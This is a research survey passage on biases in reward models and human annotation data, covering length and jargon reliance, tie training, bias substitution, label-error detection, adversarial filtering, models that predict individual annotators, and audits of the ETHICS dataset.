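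### Five features and two rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that reward models may favour too much: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature.

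When a language model rewrites a text to add one feature, it usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 5 points, and would give it 1 more if it were longer and 0.5 more if it had no typos. If GPT-4o lengthens the answer and corrects its typos, the new version scores 6.5, so comparing it with the original makes length look worth 1.5 points instead of 1.

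Their remedy is to have the language model rewrite the answer twice, first lengthening it and then shortening the lengthened version. Both rewrites lack typos, so they score 6.5 and 5.5, and the difference is the correct 1 point. This works on average if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature.

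The method cannot remove a change that always accompanies the feature. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of an answer about exercise also includes a recommended daily duration and a remark about stress hormones. Shortening it again would probably remove this information along with the extra words, so the measured effect of length would include the effect of the added information.

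### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare models with people in two ways. Let *R*ᵢ′ be the answer with more of the feature in pair *i*, and *R*ᵢ the one with less. As before, a square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and *h*ᵢ equals 1 if a majority of three people preferred *R*ᵢ′. Over *N* pairs,

skew = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*r*(*R*ᵢ′) > *r*(*R*ᵢ)]

miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σᵢ | [*r*(*R*ᵢ′) > *r*(*R*ᵢ)] − *h*ᵢ |.

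Skew is how often the model prefers the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority.

A model should prefer a feature as often as people do, which need not be zero or 50 percent of the time. On average, four reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs and people did in 33.7 percent, so the models' excess reliance on length was 26.4 points. The models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs and people did in 20.9 percent, a gap of 26.6 points. People preferred lists as often as the models did, so there was no gap for structure.

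Miscalibration can reveal a problem that skew does not. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so only a little less often, but often on different pairs. The models disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of pairs, while a coin toss would have disagreed on half.

The researchers also correlated choices with how much more of a feature one answer had than the other. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people tended slightly to choose answers with less of these features, while the model tended to choose answers with more.

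The results for jargon suggest how such a gap can arise. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none. But when a response was edited to change only its jargon, people rejected the version with jargon in about four pairs out of five. Perhaps the technical answers in the training data were better for other reasons, and the models learned to reward the jargon.

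### Retraining on edited pairs

To reduce the models' reliance on each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and added it to the rejected response. They then trained the models to keep preferring the other response. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

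The improvement in miscalibration came mostly from two features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The researchers attribute the last two results to overcorrection. The models already favored lists as much as people did, and flattery slightly less than people did. But in every edited pair the response with the feature was the rejected one, so the pairs could not teach a model that people sometimes prefer a list.

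*RewardExplainer* (2026) extends this kind of retraining to features that nobody has listed in advance. A language model proposes features that could explain a reward model's choices, and the researchers keep those that seem unrelated to response quality. They then add these features to rejected responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Someone must still decide which features are relevant, and the edits still train the model only against the added features.

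### What a majority of three leaves out

Miscalibration compares each model with a panel of three people, and another panel might have chosen differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. If a share *u* of the votes is unanimous, the rate is *u* + (1 − *u*) × 2/3. For length the rate was 71.9 percent, so only about 16 percent of the votes were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two options would be unanimous 25 percent of the time, but the comparison is rough because people could also answer "tie".

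Even a perfect model would seem miscalibrated against such panels. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the shorter answer in every pair. A model that always chose the shorter answer would always match the majority preference, but panels of three would favour the longer answer on 35 percent of pairs. Some of the 32.5 percent miscalibration that remained after retraining may therefore come from the panels. The vagueness judgments raise a further concern because the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

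A majority vote can also hide disagreement between groups. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 pairs of answers differ only in length, and three people judge each pair. Half of the 300 votes come from beginners in the subject and half from specialists. The reward model gives the longer answer an average 60 percent chance of winning.

| Voters | Votes for the longer answer | Model's average probability | Excess reliance |
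|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60% | +20 points |
| Beginners | 93 of 150 (62%) | 60% | −2 points |
| Specialists | 27 of 150 (18%) | 60% | +42 points |

The model relies on length almost exactly as much as the beginners do. It appears to rely on length too much when compared with the pooled votes only because the specialists rely on it less. If a developer retrained the model to match the pooled 40 percent, it would be 22 points away from both groups, favouring answers that are too short for beginners and too long for specialists. A developer whose users are mostly beginners should therefore not retrain it.

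This comparison requires a record of who cast each vote. With 150 votes per group, the standard error is about 4 percentage points even if every vote is independent.

### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

Correcting a model's reliance on one feature to match people's preferences may create a mismatch in its reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can happen when a chatbot trains on the corrected reward.

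Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound, and longer answers tend to hedge more, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model gives *w*_L points for each standard deviation of length and *w*_C for each standard deviation of confidence. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying far from its original behaviour. The best it can then do is to multiply the original probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If both features are normally distributed, average confidence rises by

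(*w*_C − 0.5 *w*_L)/β

standard deviations. With β and both weights equal to 1, confidence rises by 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, it rises by 1. If the developer penalises length, with *w*_L = −1, it rises by 1.5. The reward for confidence is the same in all three cases, but rewarding length had favoured long, hedged answers and so held confidence down.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the penalty went from 0 to 8 points, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Shorter answers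 may also have given the model less room to reason, so overconfidence need not explain the drop in accuracy.

Length is also linked to moral verdicts. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight models to r/AmItheAsshole posts where the forum had judged the poster at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the poster, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

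Developers can easily miss such a substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. In their proof, the same corrected reward model leads to different outcomes depending on which chatbot the developer trains with it. They recommend training a chatbot with the corrected reward, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of what it writes. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

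### When length is a reason

Reducing a model's reliance on length can also remove a useful signal. If someone asks how to replace a bicycle chain, an answer with all the steps will be longer than one that omits half of them. Length is then a sign of completeness, and readers have a good reason to prefer the longer answer. If the longer answer only repeats the steps in the shorter one, its extra length is no reason to prefer it.

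Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better answer has a known label. They grouped its examples by whether the better answer was longer and more elaborately formatted than the worse one, equal in style, or plainer. They then gave some training pairs more weight and others less, aiming to raise accuracy when the better answer was plainer and lower it when the better answer was longer and more elaborate. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent in the first case and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent in the second, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

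The reweighted model depends less on style but is no better at finding the right answer across the whole benchmark. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often style and quality agree in the responses it will score. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore selects corrections separately for each dataset. For preferences without a correct label, researchers would instead have to ask people how much they value length, both when the content is the same and when it differs.

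### Training on ties

Edited pairs teach a model that a feature is bad. A developer who wants to teach it that the feature makes no difference can instead use pairs of equally good responses. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls this tie training.

They analyse a model whose score is a weighted sum of relevant features, which should affect its choices, and irrelevant ones, which should not. Even if the training labels depend only on relevant features, the model usually gives some weight to irrelevant ones. One cause is that preferred responses have more of an irrelevant feature on average. The other is that the irrelevant feature correlates with a relevant one. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from it does not help. Balancing the averages removes only the first cause, a limitation that *Style-Debiased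 DPO* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

In tie training, the developer adds pairs that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features, and labels the winner at random. If *m* is the model's lead for one response over the other, the average training loss on such a pair is

−½ [ln σ(*m*) + ln σ(−*m*)].

With *m* = 2, the loss is 0.13 when the random label matches the model's choice and 2.13 when it does not, which averages 1.13. With *m* = 0, the loss is 0.69 for either label. Training therefore pushes the lead towards zero. Because the relevant features are equal in both responses, training can shrink the lead only by reducing the weight on the irrelevant ones.

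*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work, points out that tie training stops pushing on a feature's weight once it reaches zero. Training against the feature doesn't stop there and can push the weight below zero, much as the edited pairs overcorrected for lists. Ties can also reduce reliance on features nobody has identified, provided some of the tied responses differ in them.

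Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size also predicted the better hotel almost every time.

| Training data | Test with the same link | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
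| Ordinary pairs | 92% correct | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92% correct | 83% | 87% |

Extra data alone does not explain the gain. Adding the same number of ties whose irrelevant details differed little raised accuracy on the reversed test to only 77 percent. In a separate experiment with a neural network, accuracy under a reversed link stayed near 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs.

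A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs, then choose the ties whose two responses it scores most differently. With 500 ties, this raised accuracy on a reversed hotel test to 92.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for ties chosen at random. In a second task, which used safe and unsafe responses with emojis inserted, accuracy was 68.4 percent with the selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones.

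The researchers in both studies planted the irrelevant features themselves, so it is unclear how well the method works on ordinary preference data. The method may also make models perform worse on some tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to standard training made models worse at translation and summarisation. Adding a separate probability for a tie to the Bradley–Terry formula avoided this decline.

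Ties work for moral data when people agree that a detail is irrelevant. For example, a developer could pair two versions of the story about the sister's dog that differ only in the dog's name. But an evenly split vote doesn't show that people find a detail irrelevant. If half the annotators firmly prefer long answers and half firmly prefer short ones, random labels would teach the model to ignore length, even though it matters to all of them. Developers should therefore use pairs that individual annotators call equal, not pairs that split the vote evenly.

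### Copying people's mistakes

A model that matches people also shares their biases. Even if it relied on flattery no more than people do, it would still choose the flattering answer about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retrained models chose it less often than people did, and the models' miscalibration rose slightly. Judged against people's choices, the retraining overcorrected, but a developer who thinks flattery should never count in an answer's favour would see this as an improvement.

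Tie training does not avoid this problem, because someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good. A commenter on the post about tie training raised the case of judges who reward whatever looks good at a glance. The researchers replied that ties chosen by more careful judges would reduce a model's reliance on superficial appeal, but could not make it less reliant than those judges are. If a flattering answer also misled the careful judges, they would prefer it to an equally good plain one, and the pair would not enter the training data as a tie.

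## Telling contested items from errors, and models that predict each annotator

A model that learns to match people's judgements also learns their mistakes. Dataset builders want to find and correct wrong labels without changing contested items. Many error-finding tools look for labels that are hard for a model to learn, but labels on contested items are also hard to learn.

### Confidence during training

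Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, track how a model's predictions for each training item change as it learns. Training usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. After epoch *e*, the model gives the recorded label *y*ᵢ of item *x*ᵢ a probability *p*ₑ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ). Over *E* epochs, the item's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

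μᵢ = (1/*E*) Σₑ *p*ₑ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

σᵢ = √( (1/*E*) Σₑ (*p*ₑ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) − μᵢ)² )

Most items have high confidence and low variability, and the researchers call them easy to learn. An item with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 has a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.03, which makes it hard to learn. An item with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.29. The researchers call such items ambiguous because the model's probabilities vary widely, whether or not people find the items ambiguous.

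To test whether low confidence is a sign of mislabelling, the researchers flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers. After they retrained the model, the flipped items had much lower confidence. A simple classifier trained only on the confidence scores separated flipped items from clean ones perfectly.

The researchers then ran this classifier on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 items in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, 67 percent of the flagged items were "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13 percent of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76 and 4 percent.

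Those percentages count errors and contested items together. In one hard-to-learn sentence, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's sloppy because one of them was careless. The recorded answer, Amy, is wrong. In another, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, because one of them has to be at work at 10 am. The recorded answer is Aaron, but Samuel is just as plausible. In SNLI's development set, which has several labels per item, the researchers found that low confidence often went with disagreement among annotators. An item's variability added little information about annotator agreement beyond what its confidence provided.

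Contested items can look like errors even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of readers would find each of 100 similar comments toxic, and each comment is labelled by the majority vote of a different panel of five readers. About 68 comments get the label "toxic" and 32 get "not toxic". A model that cannot tell the comments apart will learn to give "toxic" a probability of about 0.68, so the 32 "not toxic" labels look wrong because the model gives them a probability of only about 0.32.

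### Low confidence on toxic comments

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in three collections of offensive or hateful posts in *Don’t Blame the Data, Blame the Model*. They trained a model on one label per post and compared its confidence with the share of annotators who had chosen the majority label. The correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, so deleting low-confidence posts would tend to delete the ones people disagree about.

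Anand and colleagues then trained DisCo, a model that takes a post and an annotator's identity and predicts that annotator's label. Its confidence also fell as disagreement rose, with correlations of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.51. Overall, DisCo was more confident about majority votes than minority votes, but the reverse was true for posts on which the first model's confidence was below 0.5. They conclude that these posts contain information that a majority vote discards.

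This last result is weaker than it looks. Two of the three collections have only two labels, so a model that gives the majority label a probability below 0.5 must give the minority label more than 0.5. The first model favoured the minority label on those posts, and another model reading the same words would probably do the same. Better evidence comes from posts for which DisCo confidently predicted different labels for different annotators. It did this for a sizeable minority of the disputed posts in the two-label collections, but for only about 12 percent in the third, where the average annotator had labelled fewer than 20 posts.

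DisCo does not separate errors from contested items either. For some posts, it gave high confidence to a minority label while the first model gave low confidence to the official one. One of these posts was a homophobic curse officially labelled "supportive", which is almost certainly an error. Another was "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", which the majority found offensive and a minority did not. The two models' scores follow the same pattern for both posts, so someone still has to read them to tell the error from the disagreement.

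### Asking annotators to recheck their work

Annotators can often tell a mistake from a considered judgement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 inference items and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 explanations without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation in this second round.

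By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels on the items were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, but the items still averaged 1.5 labels each. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after the labels were checked again.

The definition is oddly strict, since an annotator who changes their mind has not necessarily corrected a mistake. One item pairs the statement that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents with the question of whether they can cost as much as $5. An annotator answered "contradicts" and later rejected the explanation for that answer, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

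Weber-Genzel and colleagues also used these errors to test automatic detectors, including two based on dataset cartography. The established detectors did significantly worse than both people and GPT models at ranking the errors first. GPT-4, now an old model, was the best automatic method but did worse than people.

### Filtering out easy items

Adversarial filtering treats predictable labels, not unpredictable ones, as the problem. If a simple classifier can guess an item's label, the item may contain a cue that gives the answer away. The most common version is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied in detail. It works as follows:

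1. Train a model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each item by the share of these predictions that match its label.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided they are above a threshold.
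5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

This filtering doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. Filtering SNLI lowered the accuracy of a hypothesis-only baseline from 72.0 to 48.5 percent. Models trained on filtered data also did better on HANS, a test in which shared words and phrases suggest the wrong answer. On one of its three parts, accuracy rose from 28.2 to 46.3 percent.

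The hazard is that contested items are unpredictable too. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items. On 800 of them, 95 percent of annotators agree, and on the other 200, 60 percent do. A model that always gives the majority answer matches a randomly drawn annotator

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

of the time. Filtering then keeps 100 of the clear items and all 200 contested ones. The same model now scores

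(100 × 95% + 200 × 60%) / 300 = 72%.

The model uses no shortcuts, and no model that gives one answer per item could score higher on either set. But a developer who saw the 16-point drop might conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts for that much of its accuracy. Filtering clear and contested items separately would avoid this mistake. If the developer kept 240 clear items and 60 contested ones, the best possible score would remain 88 percent, so the mix of items would not explain a drop.

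On the filtered SNLI, the language model RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 62.6 percent, while human performance fell from 88.1 to 77.8. The human drop suggests that some of RoBERTa's 30-point drop comes from items that people find difficult or disagree on. The rest may not all come from shortcuts, because the filter used RoBERTa's own representation of the items and so kept those that RoBERTa tends to get wrong for any reason. When the researchers filtered with an older, weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9 percent and people scored 82.3.

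Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the filtering with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models left inference items on which annotators agreed less. The items removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45 percent on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80 and 90 percent before.

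The ranking of the models also changed with the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same base model. Filtered test sets can therefore be unreliable for comparing models. This is a concern for the ETHICS benchmark of moral judgements, whose harder test set is also adversarially filtered. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for the low-agreement items and scoring models on the whole label distribution.

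Removing easy items from training data can also prevent a model from learning. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a model trained only on the most ambiguous 17 percent of WinoGrande did no better than chance. It learned successfully when they replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

Developers can avoid choosing one correct label by training a model, like DisCo, to predict what each annotator would say. Some of these models have a separate output for every annotator. Others learn a list of numbers for each annotator, called an embedding. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, describe one that adds the annotator's embedding *f*(*a*) to the text's embedding *e*(*x*). If the last step is a weighted sum, then

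score = *w*·*e*(*x*) + *w*·*f*(*a*) + *b*.

For a given annotator, the term *w*·*f*(*a*) is the same for every text, so it can make the model stricter for one annotator than another but cannot represent two people who object to different things. A more complex final step could represent that difference.

Such a model can learn an annotator's habitual answer and make little use of the text. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Petra each label the same number of comments. Nadia answers "toxic" 10 percent of the time, Omar 50 percent and Petra 90 percent. The table gives invented results for predicting their answers.

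| Input to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither text nor identity | 50% |
| Text only | 60% |
| Identity only | 77% |
| Text and identity | 80% |

The full model beats guessing by 30 points, but the comment text adds only 3 points beyond what the annotators' habits predict. Developers can measure this by removing the text and keeping the annotator's identity, a partial-input baseline for annotators.

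A model can reasonably use an annotator's habits to predict her labels, because they are real facts about her. A habit becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it instead of reading the text. If someone rewrote a friendly comment as a threat, Nadia would probably change her answer, while a model that had learned only her habit would keep the same prediction. Comparing how much each answer changed would show that the model responds to the text less than she does.

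### How stable annotators' habits are

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, analysed the four annotators of *VariErr NLI*. One chose "neither" most often and "follows" least often, and another chose "contradicts" most often. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which annotator wrote a label and its explanation, after removing as much of the item's influence as they could. It was right 57 percent of the time from a single annotation (chance is 25 percent) and 96 percent from the average of 50.

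The classifier could use writing habits in the explanations, such as length, so it would probably identify annotators less well from labels alone. But the differences between annotators carried over to items it had not seen, which random slips would not do. This is evidence that much of the variation is not noise, and it also means that annotators have stable habits a model can exploit.

The usual way of splitting the data hides that problem because the same annotators appear in training and testing. Ignatev and colleagues moved any test items from new annotators into the training data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which every annotator in the test sets had also appeared earlier. The organisers acknowledge that they did not test how well systems handle new annotators.

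A stricter split holds out annotators as well as items. If 100 people have each labelled the same 1,000 items, developers could train on the labels that 80 of them gave to 800 items, and test on the labels the other 20 gave to the remaining 200. Testing on the unused labels as well shows whether a failure comes from new items or new people. The model has no embedding for a new annotator, so it needs other information, such as a few of that person's earlier labels or their demographic details.

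### What demographics add

Demographic details may help less than expected. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) gave a toxicity model extra layers for groups of annotators who shared one attribute, such as an age band. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) recount in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that the model did no better than one without the extra layers or one with randomly shuffled groups. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that demographic attributes do not explain how people annotate.

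Zhang and Çöltekin disagree. They used the same toxicity data and a hate-speech dataset, but gave their model each annotator's education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality all at once, plus details such as income or parenthood. Its F1 score for individual labels was 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. They attribute the earlier null result to too few labels per annotator to train such separate parts.

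A combination of attributes may also identify an individual annotator. Seven attributes with four values each allow 16,384 combinations, far more than the 2,316 annotators in the hate-speech data, and all but one of them appeared in training. The model could therefore recognise many annotators from their profiles and learn their individual labelling habits. A control could give each annotator somebody else's whole profile and use it consistently in training and testing. If the model did equally well, it would be using the profiles to recognise people, not learning what their backgrounds have in common. Testing on annotators who were not in the training data would address the same doubt.

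### Scoring a predicted distribution

Some projects need only the shares of people who would give each label, not each person's answer. How good a prediction looks then depends on the score. With *s*ₖ again the annotators' share for label *k* and *m*ₖ the model's prediction, two common scores, both better when lower, are

cross-entropy = −Σₖ *s*ₖ ln *m*ₖ

Manhattan distance = Σₖ |*s*ₖ − *m*ₖ|.

Cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a term for how divided the annotators are. A perfect prediction therefore scores 0.67 when annotators split 60 to 40, but 0 when they are unanimous. Manhattan distance is 0 for any perfect prediction.

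The scores can also rank two predictions in opposite order. Suppose 10 percent of annotators find a comment toxic.

| Predicted share for "toxic" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that some annotators chose, while Manhattan distance measures only how far the predicted shares are from the annotators' actual shares.

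With small panels, Manhattan distance can favour a model that predicts no disagreement. Suppose 90 percent of all readers find a comment harmless, and five readers chosen at random label it. A model that correctly predicts 90 percent has an average distance of 0.24 from the panel's shares. A model that predicts 100 percent has an average distance of 0.20, because most such panels are unanimous. Under cross-entropy, the correct prediction has the best average score.

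Neither score takes the order of the ratings into account. If annotators rate a remark's sarcasm from 1 to 6 and half choose 1, a quarter choose 2 and a quarter choose 3, then predicting that everyone will choose 4 gives a Manhattan distance of 2. Predicting that everyone will choose 6 gives the same distance. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each share of the ratings that has to move by the number of steps it moves, then adds the results, so the two predictions score 2.25 and 4.25.

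*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) compares models that classify how one sentence relates to the next, such as by giving a reason or a contrast. With 5 classes, the best model depended on the score. A model trained on label distributions had the best cross-entropy, but a model with annotator embeddings had the best Manhattan distance. With 17 classes, the label-distribution model was better on both scores, and the annotator-embedding model's accuracy at predicting individual annotators fell from 84 to 44 percent.

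An average over all items can also hide a trade-off. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that training on label distributions improved predictions for contested comments but worsened them for unanimous ones, and that the models marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, such training raised a model's recall on the most disputed class from 0.608 to 0.706. Developers should therefore report scores for clear and contested items separately.

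### Results from a shared task

Leonardelli and colleagues describe the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which teams predict both label distributions and individual annotators' answers. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found it behaved counterintuitively. They used Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales and Manhattan distance for the other two. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common distribution or label. Lower scores are better, and scores are not comparable between rows.

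| Dataset | Annotators | Distribution: best | Distribution: baseline | Individual labels: best | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The overall winner was a language model given as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in its input. Its builders found that these examples helped a great deal and that demographics had a negligible effect, although another team got better results from an older kind of model by adding annotators' nationality and ethnicity. The top three teams all predicted individual answers, then combined them into a distribution.

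Predicting individual annotators' labels was hardest for irony. The baseline, which used neither the text nor the annotator's identity, was wrong 31.6 percent of the time and tied for second place. Only the winner did significantly better, with an error rate of 28.9 percent. One reason ignoring individuals can work so well, according to Ignatev and colleagues, is that when most annotators agree with the majority label, a model that predicts only that label has an easier task and is still usually right.

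The gains were much larger for paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled every item. Those datasets give a model many examples of each person's judgement, but also make each person's habits easy to learn. The leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label if a system sees the explanation for the item under test. The organisers' two baselines, random guessing and the most common answer, did not use the annotator's identity. A third baseline that always predicted each annotator's most common answer would show how much of the gain came from habit.

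## What audits of ethics datasets have found

Models that predict individual annotators' labels need a record of who gave each label, but the best-known datasets of moral judgements rarely provide one. ETHICS includes only items on which people agreed, Scruples gives vote counts, and Moral Stories contains actions that writers produced to fit a stated norm. These choices affect which shortcuts an auditor can find.

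### Clear cases only

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them, and the longer ones came from r/AmItheAsshole. Three of the five parts are named after families of moral theory: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges actions by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which starts from character). The table gives the question behind each part's labels and the agreement required to keep an item.

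| Part | What the label answers | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for claiming to deserve something? | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Does the character show this trait? | 3 of 3 |
| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a duty that comes with a role? | 4 of 5 |
| Utilitarianism | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it? | majority of 7 |
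| Commonsense, short | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 4 of 5 |
| Commonsense, long | Same question, for Reddit posts | 95% of at least 100 votes |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left moral dilemmas out of their dataset. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. Without dilemmas, most of the labels are ones that few readers would dispute, so it is easier to look for shortcuts by counting a model's mistakes.

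Agreement among four out of five workers is a fairly weak filter. If 60 percent of people would call an action wrong, five random workers reach that level of agreement 42 percent of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases they agree on the minority's answer. The Reddit threshold counts upvotes rather than independent verdicts, so it is less strict than it looks. One comment with 1,900 upvotes outweighs twenty dissenting comments with five upvotes each. In one post that passed the threshold, someone who had been out of work for over a year pretended to have a job and spent the days in a public library. The post is labelled "clearly in the wrong", which people outside the forum might find harsh.

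The builders took several precautions against cues. They balanced the labels of the Reddit posts, so a model can't score well by always siding with the narrator. They also kept edited posts out of the test sets, since posters sometimes add remarks after reading the verdict. For several parts of the dataset, workers wrote similar scenarios with different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, so the labels don't depend only on the judgement of the scenario's writer.

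The justice and deontology parts also use strict scoring, giving a model credit only if it labels every example in a related group correctly. A model that guesses would do this about 6 percent of the time. Under this rule, a cue shared by all the examples in a group is of little use.

### Ordinary and hard test scores

ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a "hard" one made by adversarial filtering. The table shows average scores across the five parts for models available in 2020.

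| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Average of word vectors, ignoring word order | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-base, trained on ETHICS | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on ETHICS | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on ETHICS | 71.0% | 47.9% |

Vocabulary alone predicts some labels. The word-averaging model scored 62.9 percent on the commonsense part, where guessing scores 50, although it can distinguish "I hit him" from "he hit me" only by the pronouns.

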